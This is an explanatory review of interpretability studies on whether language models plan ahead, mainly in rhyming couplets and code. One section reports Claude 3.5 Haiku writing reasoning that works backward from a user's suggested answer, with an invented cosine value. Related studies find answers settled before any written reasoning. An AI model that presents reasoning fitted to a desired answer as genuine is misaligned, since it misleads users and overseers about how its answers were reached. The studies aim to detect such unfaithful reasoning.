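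A third case is a better example. The model was asked to arrange digits into the largest possible number, and its code began with "digits.sort()". A feature in layer 17 promoted "sort" after the model had read the whole prompt but before it had written any working code. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote a coherent program that returned the largest single digit. This program began with "max_num" instead of "digits" and used a different method. But "sort" comes almost immediately after the first word, so the plan is much shorter than the couplet's.

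### How often the model planned, and what training changed

The pipeline labelled 13 of the 60 tasks as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. The researchers left "can't say" cases out of their counts and did not report how many there were, although they spent much of their effort on them. The figure of 13 depends on accepting cases like the tetrahedral one as planning. The researchers found no clear rule for when the model plans, and it sometimes switched between planning and improvisation from one token to the next.

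They then gave the 24 labelled tasks to the base model, the version without instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If the two groups were equally difficult for it, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. But programs that need a formula or a sorting key are probably harder for reasons besides planning.

On the tetrahedral task, the base model had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and it wrote a wrong formula that used the minus sign. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. On the digits task, its features pointed to "max" and it never sorted the list. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice of plan but does not create the ability to plan.

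Hanna and Ameisen found a similarly mixed pattern in Qwen-3. Base models were slightly better than instruction-tuned ones at choosing "an" but much worse at choosing "is", even though the base models could do the subtraction. The researchers attribute this to the training data, since ordinary text has plenty of articles such as "an", while instruction tuning emphasises mathematics.

### Working back from a suggested answer

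Models often write out their reasoning before they answer. If the answer is already fixed, a model may write the reasoning to fit it, much as it can write the middle of a line to fit the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found a case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly, and multiply it by 5. The prompt included a claim that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The true value is about 0.755, so 0.8 could be mistaken for honest rounding.

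The attribution graph pointed to another source. Features for the suggested "4", for "5" and for division by 5 combined and led to a feature for "4 / 5 → 0.8", which led to "say 8". The researchers then suppressed each group of features. Suppressing "say 8" or "4 / 5 → 0.8" made answers beginning with "8" less likely, and suppressing "4", "5" or "divide by 5" also moved the model away from 0.8.

To test other targets, the researchers changed the hint in the prompt, not the model's features. Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the answer the user suggested. A wrong hint caused some second-guessing on a problem Haiku could solve, the square root of 0.64, but never changed the result.

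This is good evidence that a later number determined an earlier one, since 0.8 is useful mainly because it leads to 4. But the goal came from the prompt, so the case shows how Haiku worked towards a given answer rather than how it chose one. Lindsey and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial, and they had a clear idea of what they would find. Their graphs don't show why Haiku used the hint, because they leave out how attention patterns form.

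### Answers fixed before the reasoning starts

Hanna and Ameisen did not attempt such tests, because Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters struggle with these tasks. Other researchers have looked for answers that open models settle on before they write any reasoning. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) describes probes meant to detect, before the reasoning begins, whether a hint will change the model's answer. Two other studies also changed the activations.

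Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five instruction-tuned models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They took the activations at the last token before the reasoning, averaged them separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. On most tasks, this direction separated future "yes" answers from future "no" answers, ranking a random pair with one of each in the right order more than 90% of the time. It did worse on logical deduction, where the models benefited most from reasoning in writing.

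Adding or subtracting this direction often reversed the answer, more often than random directions of the same length did. The written reasoning sometimes included false statements that supported the new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion didn't follow from it.

However, Cox and colleagues applied the change at every token the model wrote, including the answer itself. They acknowledge that this may have pushed the model towards "yes" at the end without altering any earlier decision. Such a push could produce correct reasoning followed by the wrong conclusion. The answers were also not entirely fixed in advance, because every model changed more than half its answers on one of the four tasks when the researchers replaced its reasoning with a misleading version.

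They had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried, a model trained to deliberate before it answers. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two such models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied the model's decision whether to call an external tool, such as a search function. A probe could accurately predict this decision before the model produced its first token of reasoning.

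At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test set and which way the decision was pushed. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B originally wrote that it could not play music, but with steering it wrote a justification for setting the volume to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered both while the model processed the prompt and throughout its response, so their result has the same ambiguity.

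Neither study used sparse features, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used them to test five open models in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They identified the features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Removing these shared features lowered the probability of the answer, while removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect. But they removed the features at the position where the model gives its answer, so the features may not have been active before the reasoning began.

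A test closer to the carrot couplet would change the features for an answer only at the last token before the reasoning, then let the model write without further interference. If both the reasoning and the answer changed, continued steering towards the answer could not be the cause.

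## Do open models hold a rhyme in features before they write the line?

Qwen-3 models can represent "accountant" one word early and use that representation to choose "an". A rhyming couplet can call for a plan that spans a whole line, and researchers have used the same kinds of features to look for such plans in open models. They have mostly found that the models return to the sound of the first line while writing the second, and they have found little sign that the models choose the rhyming word in advance.

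### The carrot couplet in Gemma 2 2B

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* includes the closest repeat of the Haiku example. The researchers gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They applied the pipeline from their study of code to the predictions leading up to the rhyme. They found no group of features that both promoted a later word and changed the words leading to it when suppressed.

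The researchers also manually examined the roughly 26,000 features behind the prediction of "habit". Some were active on phonetic symbols such as "/et/", and others on expressions of compulsion such as "must" and "had to grab". The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last position before that word. The researchers' working hypothesis is that the model improvises, combining sound and meaning late to select the rhyme. The line fits this account, because "crunchy" suits a carrot but leads oddly to "habit".

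This is good evidence against an early plan for the word "habit", but weaker evidence against a plan for its sound. The criteria require a feature for the word itself, so a feature for "/et/" would fail them even if the model used it to plan. The dictionaries were also trained on the base model and cover only MLP outputs. The test used only one poem, and even Haiku showed planned-word features in only about half of its poems.

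### How Qwen-3 finds its rhymes

Hanna and Ameisen tested many more couplets. To avoid poems the models might have memorised, they had Qwen-3 32B write 985 new first lines on 43 topics. Each model then wrote a second line with greedy decoding.

The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time and matched at least the vowel about 80% of the time. For the first line "Two hearts entwined where vows take root," it wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit." The 8-billion-parameter model wrote "A love that time cannot undo," which matches only the vowel. The smallest models often didn't rhyme at all.

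The researchers then built attribution graphs for up to 100 successful rhymes per model. One couplet by the 14-billion-parameter model begins "Fury burns where calm once stayed" and continues "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Its graph suggests the following sequence:

1. At the end of the first line, features for the sound "-ayed" are active alongside features that mark the end of a line of poetry.
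2. The model starts the second line with little sign of planning.
3. About halfway through, "near end of line" features become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line.
4. Attention copies the rhyme sound into the second line, where features for it stay active until the model writes "laid".
5. "End of line" features then make the model finish the line.

The graph can't show what directs attention back to the first line, so Hanna and Ameisen tested this part of the circuit with separate interventions. The results below exclude the smallest model, which often behaved differently from the others.

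| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Multiply "end of line" features by 5 early in the second line | The line ends early |
| Multiply them by −5 after a finished couplet | The model keeps extending the line |
| Multiply them by −5 at the end of the first line | Fewer than 20% of second lines rhyme |
| Multiply "near end of line" features by 5 early in the second line | A rhyme appears more than two tokens early |
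| Multiply them by −5 throughout the second line | Fewer than 20% of second lines rhyme |

The researchers selected only couplets that rhymed before the intervention. The altered lines remained fluent, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the lost rhymes.

Suppressing the "near end of line" features made five attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) attend less to the end of the first line. To test the role of attention more directly, the researchers redirected that attention to the start of the text instead of suppressing the features. The models then rhymed much less often, though still 20 to 30 percentage points more often than when the researchers suppressed the features. Other heads probably carry some of the rhyme information too.

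Boosting the "near end of line" features sometimes produced several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". This suggests that attention retrieves a sound that fits many words. If the model had already chosen one word for the end of the line, boosting these features early should have produced that word.

### Replacing the sound of the first line

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the rhyme features at the end of the first line hold a plan. They applied the swap described earlier, with multipliers of −3 for the old rhyme and 7 for the new, and then had the model write the second line.

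The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if vowel-only rhymes are counted. The researchers compare these figures with the models' ordinary rhyming ability, which is modest. But they steered only couplets that had originally rhymed, and the models may have found the first lines of those couplets easier to rhyme than average.

The difference between exact and vowel-only rhymes may arise partly because Qwen-3 has separate features for vowels and final consonants. If the search rule missed a consonant feature, an intervention could change the vowel of "-ayed" to that of "-ight" but leave the final "d" in place.

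Hanna and Ameisen count the result as forward planning. But changing the sound of a word the model has just read is much like editing the prompt, so the model could also have produced this result by choosing the rhyme at the last moment.

In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, steering changed more than the ending of the line. The researchers counted how many tokens the steered and original lines shared before they first differed, then did the same for lines the model sampled at random without steering. Steered lines diverged sooner than sampled ones in these two models, but not in the two smallest. This shows that steering can affect earlier words, but not that those words prepare for the new rhyme.

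### Does the steered line suit the new rhyme?

To look for that preparation, Hanna and Ameisen compared how well the original and steered lines could accommodate the new rhyme. Suppose that steering towards "-ight" changed "Hope flickers where the shadows laid" to "Hope flickers in the fading light". (The second line is invented for illustration.) The test then has three steps:

1. Remove the last word from both lines, leaving "Hope flickers where the shadows" and "Hope flickers in the fading".
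2. Give each incomplete line back to the model, together with the first line of the couplet, and steer towards "-ight" again.
3. Count how often the model completes each line with an "-ight" rhyme.

If the models planned backward, words like "fading" should make the steered line lead to the new rhyme more often, but the models produced that rhyme about equally often from both lines.

Because decoding is greedy, a model that completes its own steered line under the same steering should choose the same last word as before, so its success rate should match the original steering result. The more informative result is that the new rhyme fit the unsteered line just as well, even though the model wrote that line without steering towards the rhyme. The changes in the steered line's wording therefore gave the new rhyme no clear advantage, which counts against strong backward planning.

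Steering at 7 times the normal activation could hide a small advantage by forcing a rhyme into either line. But more than half the attempts at an exact rhyme still failed, so a better-prepared line could have succeeded more often.

The researchers also removed the steering and counted how often each line ended in the *original* rhyme:

| Line given to the model | Steering | Rhyme counted | Result |
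|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Towards the new rhyme | New | About the same as the steered line |
| Steered | Towards the new rhyme | New | About the same as the original line |
| Original | None | Original | Nearly 100% |
| Steered | None | Original | Nearly 60% |

The last two rows are weaker evidence than they seem that the model had shaped the original line for its rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen point out that they selected couplets in which the model had completed that line successfully. With greedy decoding, it would complete the line the same way again. The steered lines were not selected this way, so the gap between 100% and 60% exaggerates how much better the original wording suits the rhyme. A fairer comparison would use another unsteered line for the same couplet, chosen without checking whether it rhymed.

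*What's the plan?* reports evidence of backward planning in every model it tested, including Qwen-3 models, using the fill-in test described earlier. The difference from Hanna and Ameisen's results may arise because only they leave the first line of the couplet in place. The model can retrieve the rhyme sound from that line even if the second line contains no preparation, so their test could miss weak preparation that the fill-in test detects.

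### Features for a particular word

Most of the Qwen-3 graphs contain features for a sound in the second line, but a few look more like planning because they contain a "say X" feature that promotes a particular word while other words must still come before it. In one couplet that ends "in the night", a "say night" feature is active before the phrase is complete. Such features often appear with rhymes that need a short lead-in phrase.

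To find out whether these features can produce the set-up, Hanna and Ameisen tried them outside poetry. They took 100 inputs from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and cut each off after 5 to 15 tokens. They then set "say X" features to 3, 5 or 7 times their original activations and let the model continue. For each continuation, they asked three questions:

- Does it contain the target word? A program checked this.
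- Is it coherent up to that word? A Claude model judged this, and agreed with the researchers on 80% of a sample of 100.
- Did the preceding words change to fit the target? The researchers judged this by hand, because Claude's answers were unreliable.

In one story, a girl "saw a cat and started to follow it". Boosting the "night" feature changed this to "saw a cat in the night". Boosting "dream" produced phrases such as "recurring dream" and "American dream".

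Larger models wrote the target word more often. They also adapted the words before it more often when the continuation was coherent and contained the target word. But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of all continuations were coherent, contained the target word, and adapted the words before it. The results also depended on steering strength, and some interventions made the model write little except the target word.

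These phrases are weak evidence of planning because "in the night" and "American dream" are common expressions. The feature may promote a stored phrase that ends in the target word, a possibility the researchers themselves raise. The stories also show what a feature can do when boosted, not how much the model relies on it in a couplet. A better test would suppress "say night" while the model writes its own couplet and check whether "in the" disappears along with "night".

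### Why longer plans might appear later

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning increases with scale and that forward planning appears before backward planning. But they rarely saw Qwen-3 plan several tokens ahead, even at 14 billion parameters. They found that the model uses different mechanisms for articles and couplets, so learning to plan for "an" doesn't necessarily enable it to plan a line of verse.

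They suggest that models learn backward planning late because a model has to both represent the later word and learn which earlier words would lead to it in each kind of text. Ordinary pre-training may also do little to encourage planning. If a model fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can still predict the noun. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output would have to continue from its mistake, which might encourage planning more. The study did not test these explanations, and it covered only one model family.

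### Fetching the rhyme late

The Qwen-3 circuit suggests a third possibility, late retrieval, between planning and improvisation. The model holds the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, starts the second line without using it, and retrieves it a few words before the second line ends. This is earlier than in improvisation but later than in Haiku's couplet.

A model that retrieves the rhyme late in the line can still prepare for it over a few words. If it retrieves "-ight" three words before the end of the line, it could choose "in the night", even if the rest of the line had nothing to do with the rhyme. This would look like short-range planning, but the model wouldn't need to have chosen "night" before starting the line.

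The timing of an intervention could help separate late retrieval from a Haiku-style plan. Suppose a researcher changes the sound at the end of the first line only after the model has written half of the second. Under late retrieval, the second line's ending should change, because the model has yet to fetch the sound. If the newline already holds a chosen word, the change should have much less effect. Changing the sound during the first half of the second line and then restoring it should have no effect under late retrieval. Hanna and Ameisen steered from the start of the second line, so their main result fits both accounts.

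The experiments on "near end of line" features favour late retrieval, since those features control when the rhyme appears. But in the larger models, steered lines diverge early, which is evidence against pure late retrieval because it should leave the beginning of the line unchanged. The early divergence could also be a side effect of such strong steering, which could be checked by changing unrelated features equally strongly.

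Evidence from other methods also supports late retrieval of the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* reports that Qwen-3 models of every size tested depend on the last word of the first line throughout the second line. Jacopin found no effect on the rhyme when changing the newline in small open models.

McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, identified an attention head in Llama 3.2 1B that can retrieve rhymes. They asked the model for words that rhyme with a given word and replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output for a different word. Replacing this head's output moved the model an average of about 48% of the way from one rhyme to the other, compared with 19% for the next most influential head. The head attends from the end of the prompt to the word to be rhymed, and its output promotes tokens with similar sounds, including some in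 other languages.

Two other heads had nearly identical attention patterns. When McLaughlin and colleagues switched off all three, the model could no longer produce a rhyme as a single token, but it still could when any one of them was left on. The prompt asks for a rhyme immediately, with no line to write first, so this test can't show whether the model plans. It does show that even a small model can retrieve a sound when the prompt calls for a rhyme.

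### A rhyme feature at the newline in Gemma 2 9B

Late retrieval doesn't explain how every open model rhymes. *What's the plan?* describes a feature for "night" rhymes in Gemma 2 9B that is active on the last word of the first line and on the newline after it. In a sample of 100 couplets, the feature was consistently active on that newline but not on the newline after the second line, when the model no longer needs the rhyme.

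The researchers also used this feature to change a couplet that began "In silence, the strongest hearts sometimes softly weep". At the newline, they added the difference between the decoder vectors for "-ight" and "-eep". The model ended its line with the new rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts. Without steering, its lines ended in phrases like "secrets they gently keep", while one steered line read "For dreams that vanished in the lonely, darkest night."

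This result is better evidence of a stored rhyme than a change at the last word. But it comes from one prompt, needed a tuned steering strength, and concerns a rhyme sound rather than a particular word. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B showed no such activity at the newline. Size alone can't explain these differences, since Gemma 2 9B is smaller than the Qwen-3 model that seems to get its rhymes from the first line.

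Gemma 2 9B also retrieves rhyme information while writing. Two attention heads attend to both the last word of the first line and the newline throughout the second line, but they usually influence the next word only near the end of that line. In four examples, the researchers ran the model without steering and replaced only these heads' outputs with the ones they produce under steering. This reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between two continuations, such as "every trick" and "sun and rain". The model can therefore store a rhyme before the line begins but use it mostly near the end.

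## Where is the rhyme held, according to tests that use no sparse features?

Searching a dictionary can find a plan only if the dictionary has features for it. Two studies of rhyming avoid this limit by changing a model's activation vectors directly. *What's the plan?* adds a direction to the vector at one token, while *Where's the Plan?* replaces the vector with one from another poem. Both intervene at the last word of the first line or at the newline after it, then let the model write.

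### Steering with a difference of averages

To steer a model from "-ing" rhymes to "-ight" rhymes, researchers run it on many first lines that end in each sound. They record the residual stream at the same layer and position each time, for instance at the newline, and average the vectors for each group. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

s = μ(-ight) − μ(-ing)

They then give the model a new line that ends in "-ing" and add the vector at that layer and position:

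h' = h + m·s

Both studies set the multiplier m to 1.5. If h equaled the "-ing" average, a multiplier of 1 would move it exactly to the "-ight" average, and 1.5 would move it 50% farther in the same direction. *What's the plan?* reports that 1 often works, but slightly larger values have a more consistent effect because they compensate for errors in the averages.

Details that vary from line to line mostly average out, leaving whatever consistently differs between the two groups. That can include subject matter as well as sound, for example if most of the "-ight" lines end in "night". The researchers found that their vectors worked better when the last words varied, so they rewrote the lines for rhyme families in which one word dominated.

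### Replacing a vector with one from another poem

In activation patching, which needs no averages, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in the last word of the first line, such as "doom" and "dread". They save the vector at one layer and position from the "dread" run and put it in the same place in the "doom" run. If the second line then rhymes with "dread", that one vector was enough to change the rhyme.

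*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two uses of the method. Moving activations from an intact prompt into a corrupted one tests which are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and moving them the other way tests which are necessary to maintain it. A single patch between two ordinary poems can test both necessity and sufficiency. Losing the old rhyme suggests that the original vector was needed, and gaining the new one shows that the replacement was sufficient. The rhyme studies count new rhymes, which general damage to the model would rarely produce.

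Patching a position at one layer changes what later tokens can retrieve from it in higher layers, but they can still retrieve the original information in lower layers. Repeating the patch at each layer in turn therefore shows both the depth and the position from which the model retrieves the rhyme.

### Steering at the last word in 23 models

*What's the plan?* covers 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. For each of ten rhyme families, the researchers used 85 first lines to compute averages and kept 20 for testing. They steered between 20 pairs of families and sampled 50 second lines for each test line, which gave 1,000 couplets per pair. For each pair, they chose the layer and position where steering worked best.

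Steering at the last word worked in every model. In most of them, it produced the target rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes. The main exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly even without steering.

The steered lines often diverged from the unsteered ones well before the rhyme. Gemma 2 9B continued "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

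The researchers used the fill-in test described earlier to check whether such changes prepare for the rhyme. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than the other rhymes on average. Lines written under steering led to their new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to their own, so steering changed the words before the rhyme to suit it.

The researchers also compared the model's predictions with and without steering at each token of the second line. Steering changed the most likely next token at more positions in larger and instruction-tuned models, but the position of the first change depended much less on model size. Larger models seem to use the rhyme more, but they don't necessarily start using it much earlier.

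The results hardly changed when the researchers kept only test lines whose last word is a single token in every model. They tested this because rhyming words that are split into several tokens might share their last token. Steering would then swap one piece of spelling for another, without needing a representation of sound. Roughly 70% of the rhyming words are single tokens in the Gemma models, and about half are in the Qwen3 and Llama models.

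### Two models that use the newline

Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, both base and instruction-tuned. It worked in the middle layers and was slightly less effective than steering at the last word, which typically works in lower layers.

The researchers suspect that some information bypasses the newline and travels directly from the last word to the second line. To test this in Gemma 3 27B, they blocked attention to the last word, the newline, or both. The model rhymed well when it could use either token, but badly when it could use neither. Its lines led most reliably to the rhyme when both were available. The newline must still have had access to the last word, since otherwise it would have had no rhyme to pass on.

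In Gemma 2 9B, the two attention heads described earlier, in layers 30 and 31, reproduce 59% to 93% of steering's effect at points where steering changes which of two continuations the model prefers. The table gives the logit of the steered continuation's first token minus the logit of the original continuation's first token, so a positive number means the model prefers the steered continuation.

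| First line ends in | Original / steered continuation | No steering | Full steering | Two heads changed | Effect reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brick | "every trick" / "sun and rain" | −2.6 | 5.48 | 4.61 | 89% |
| pain | "in vain" / "quite sick" | −3.37 | 4.77 | 1.47 | 59% |
| wing | "where true joy will sing" / "bathed in golden light" | −14.5 | 3.39 | 2.06 | 93% |
| height | "day and the night" / "the ages they sing" | −4.94 | 0.93 | −1.07 | 66% |

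For "brick", the heads moved the difference by 7.21, which is 89% of the 8.08 that steering moved it. For "height", they closed two thirds of the gap, but the original words still scored higher. MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turn the retrieved rhyme into particular words, and patching these MLPs reproduces almost the whole effect. The researchers chose positions where steering had a large effect, so the percentages may not be typical of the whole line.

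### Questions answered with "a" or "an"

The same study tested steering on questions with one-noun answers. The nouns came in pairs such as "eye" and "heart", where one takes "an" and the other takes "a". For each noun, the researchers averaged activations at or next to the question mark across 13 questions. They then steered the model from one noun to the other.

In all 23 models, steering towards a noun that takes "a", such as "heart", made "a" more common and "an" less common, and steering towards a noun that takes "an" had the opposite effect. The nouns themselves were harder to change. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering towards another produced the new noun much less often than a question about the new noun did. Steering worked better on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which could lead to "elephant" or "whale".

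*What's the plan?* treats the change of article as evidence of backward planning. But answers to questions about eyes normally begin with "an", so the two averages differ in the coming article as well as the noun. The steering vector could promote "a" directly rather than through the noun.

A smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B addresses this objection. In one question, there were 7 keys but 4 were lost, and the answer begins "Now there". When the researchers steered from the answer 3 towards the answer 1, the model wrote "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt without steering, it never wrote "1". The vector must therefore have changed the number as well as the verb.

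But this case was unusually successful. Across the test questions, steering from 3 to 1 produced "is" only about 9% of the time, and "1" about as often. There were ten such questions, so if the one about keys was among them, it accounts for nearly all the verb changes. Steering from 1 to 3 changed the verb to "are" in 53% of cases but never changed the number, which is what we would expect if the vector acted directly on the verb.

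### A partial repeat on three models

Jacopin repeated the rhyme steering on three of the 23 models. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering reduced the share of lines that rhymed from 60% to 30%. In Gemma 2 2B, it increased the share by 20 percentage points at a multiplier of 1.

Jacopin objects to using the same multiplier for every model because the steering vectors vary tenfold in length. But the lengths were 4.0 for Llama 3.2 1B, 11.5 for Llama 3.2 3B and 116.1 for Gemma 2 2B, so the longest is 29 times the shortest. If longer vectors steer more strongly, differences between models may partly reflect how strongly the researchers steered each one.

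This criticism is partly right, but the strength of a push also depends on the size of the model's activations. A vector of length 100 is a small change to a residual stream of length 1,000 but a drastic one to a stream of length 50. The multiplier already scales the push to the gap between the two rhyme families in each model. A fairer comparison would also report the vector's length as a fraction of the residual stream's, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did for Claude Opus 4.6. Matching the absolute lengths did not remove the difference that Jacopin found between the model families.

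The repeat also differed in how it chose the layer and what it counted. Jacopin steered at a fixed layer, 80% of the way through each model, and counted how often the line still rhymed with the first. The original researchers chose the best layer and counted how often the target rhyme appeared. The repeat therefore neither confirms nor contradicts their main result.

An earlier experiment conflicts with it more directly. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried mean-difference steering on 20 rhyme groups in Gemma 2 2B, and it succeeded less than 0.5% of the time in every group. Five other methods, including activation patching, also failed to redirect the rhyme. The same steering procedure could change a factual answer from "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39%, so a simple coding error probably doesn't explain the failures. Jacopin initially concluded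 that only a cross-layer transcoder could reveal the planning, but a July 2026 revision limits this claim to the six alternatives tested. Different prompts may explain part of the conflict, since Jacopin's poems had four lines and began with a couplet on another rhyme.

### A rhyme that many models store and one uses

The steering study's newline results don't show whether other models lack rhyme information at that token or have it but don't use it. *Where's the Plan?* distinguishes between these possibilities in 14 models, including Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the model's second line, then tested them on 200 more. That word came eight tokens after the newline on average.

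In the largest models, probes at the last word and at the newline were much more accurate than probes at any position in the second line. To compare model sizes, the researchers measured how much more accurate a probe was at the newline than at the first token after it. In Gemma 3, this advantage rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, it was indistinguishable from zero in models with up to 8 billion parameters but clearly positive in the largest models.

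The researchers then patched activations between five pairs of prompts. In each pair, the first lines end in words with similar meanings: doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, grief and pain, fright and fear. A patch therefore changes the sound much more than the subject, which separates the two better than steering with averages does. The prompts also include the first three words of the second line, such as "when suddenly they", so the test can't show whether a plan affects how that line starts.

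The next table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when the researchers patched every layer at one position. Each figure comes from 100 lines, 20 per pair, with a 95% interval in brackets.

| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% (67–83) | 1% (0–5) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% (66–82) | 2% (1–7) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% (83–94) | 0% (0–4) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% (77–91) | 67% (57–75) |

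In the other ten models, patching the newline produced the new rhyme in 7% of lines or fewer. So Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B seem to make almost no use of the rhyme information that can be read at the newline.

When the researchers patched one layer at a time in Gemma 3 27B, the newline's effect peaked at 63% in layer 33. The 95% interval is wide, from 48% to 78%, because the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across the five pairs. The intervals in the table are probably too narrow because, unlike this one, they don't account for the tendency of lines from the same pair to behave alike.

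Two controls suggest that the effect depends on the new rhyme rather than disruption. When the researchers replaced the last word's vector with zeros, or with a vector from a sentence about the weather, the new rhyme almost never appeared. They also repeated the main comparison with mean-difference steering, again with a multiplier of 1.5. Steering the newline in Gemma 3 27B produced the target rhyme 85% to 95% of the time in layers 30 to 40, but had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B. Both studies found that the newline matters in Gemma 3 27B. The patching study did not test Gemma 2 9B.

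### How the rhyme reaches the newline

In Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, patching the last word works well in the lower layers. Around layer 30, it becomes much less effective, and patching the newline starts to work. *Where's the Plan?* calls this a handoff, in which control of the rhyme moves from the last word to the newline.

The timing makes sense if attention copies the rhyme from the last word to the newline around layer 30. A patch to the last word reaches the newline only if it is made before the copying. An early patch at the newline has little effect because attention later copies in the original rhyme.

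To find the attention heads that do the copying, the researchers ranked heads by how strongly they attended from the newline to the last word. Three heads directed about 95% or more of their attention there. Replacing the output of any single head had no effect, and replacing the outputs of the top three together had almost none. Replacing the outputs of the top five produced the new rhyme in 46% of lines.

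This result doesn't show that the heads got the rhyme from the last word, so the researchers isolated that path in two steps:

1. They ran the original prompt with only the last word's vector replaced, and recorded what the heads wrote at the newline.
2. They ran the original prompt again with nothing changed except those outputs at the newline.

Changing the same five heads made 57% of lines take the new rhyme, which is 90% of the 63% achieved by replacing the newline's whole vector at its best layer. All five heads are in layers 28 and 30, where the handoff occurs. Changing random sets of heads or the MLPs had no effect. The 90% estimate is imprecise because it comes from only five prompt pairs, and its confidence interval extends above 100%.

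The five heads in Gemma 3 27B move information about the rhyme to the newline, while the two in Gemma 2 9B move it from the last word and the newline to the second line.

### A plan, or a record of the last word?

In most models in both studies, changing the vector at the last word affects the rhyme, but changing the vector at the newline does not. *What's the plan?* takes this as evidence that the vector at the last word represents the planned rhyme. But that vector may only record the word the model has just read. The model could look back at this record when it needs a rhyme, so changing it would change the rhyme even if the model had planned nothing about the second line.

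The layers where the intervention works support the record interpretation. Steering at the last word typically works in lower layers, and *Where's the Plan?* reports successful patches of "joy" and "night" in the first two layers. Patching that early is much like editing the prompt.

Changes in the middle of the second line don't show where the rhyme is held. After "Soaring above", Gemma 2 9B could attend back to the first line, retrieve the sound "-ight", and choose "bathed in a golden" because it leads to "light". That would be planning, but the model would have formed the plan partway through the second line instead of storing it at the end of the first. McLaughlin and colleagues found that even the small Llama 3.2 1B has an attention head that can retrieve a sound for rhyming.

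A better test uses two words with the same rhyme. If the first line ends in "tight", both "night" and "light" fit, so a stored choice of word could determine which one the model will write, but a record of the sound could not. In *What's the plan?*, researchers tried to switch the second line's ending between two such words by steering at the newline. Steering changed a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

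This suggests that Gemma 2 9B mainly stores a sound, while Gemma 3 27B may also store something closer to a particular word. The evidence is limited because the researchers tested one prompt and computed the steering vectors from a handful of lines. A poor vector could explain the weak effect in the smaller model. The stronger effect in the larger model could come partly from subject matter, since lines that strongly suggest "night" may also be about darkness.

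An effect at the newline is better evidence of a plan, but the handoff in Gemma 3 27B could just be copying the record to a second place. Claude 3.5 Haiku also represented "rabbit" at the newline, and that word isn't in the first line, so the newline held more than a copy.

Researchers could test the record interpretation by computing steering vectors from ordinary prose that ends in the same words. If these vectors redirect rhymes as well as vectors from couplets do, the representation at the last word probably contains nothing specific to the coming line.

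### Why one study finds planning everywhere

*What's the plan?* calls implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found little of it in couplets, even at 14 billion parameters. Both studies count a successful change at the end of the first line as forward planning, so the record interpretation applies to both. They differ mainly in how they test for backward planning.

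Hanna and Ameisen's test can miss weak preparation because it keeps the first line and the steering, both of which the fill-in test removes. Suppose well-chosen wording raises the logit of a fitting rhyme by 1 relative to the alternatives. Without other help, this might increase the rhyme's probability from 12% to 27%, which would be clear in 1,000 samples.

If the first line and the steering add another 4 to the logit, the probabilities become 88% with the original wording and 95% with the prepared wording. A model that always takes the most likely word would write the rhyme in both cases, so its output would not show the effect of the preparation. If the steering failed because the researchers had missed a rhyme feature, it would probably fail with either wording. The two tests could therefore give different results even on the same model.

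Late retrieval could also explain both findings, since a model that prepared only the last few words for the rhyme would have some advantage in the fill-in test.

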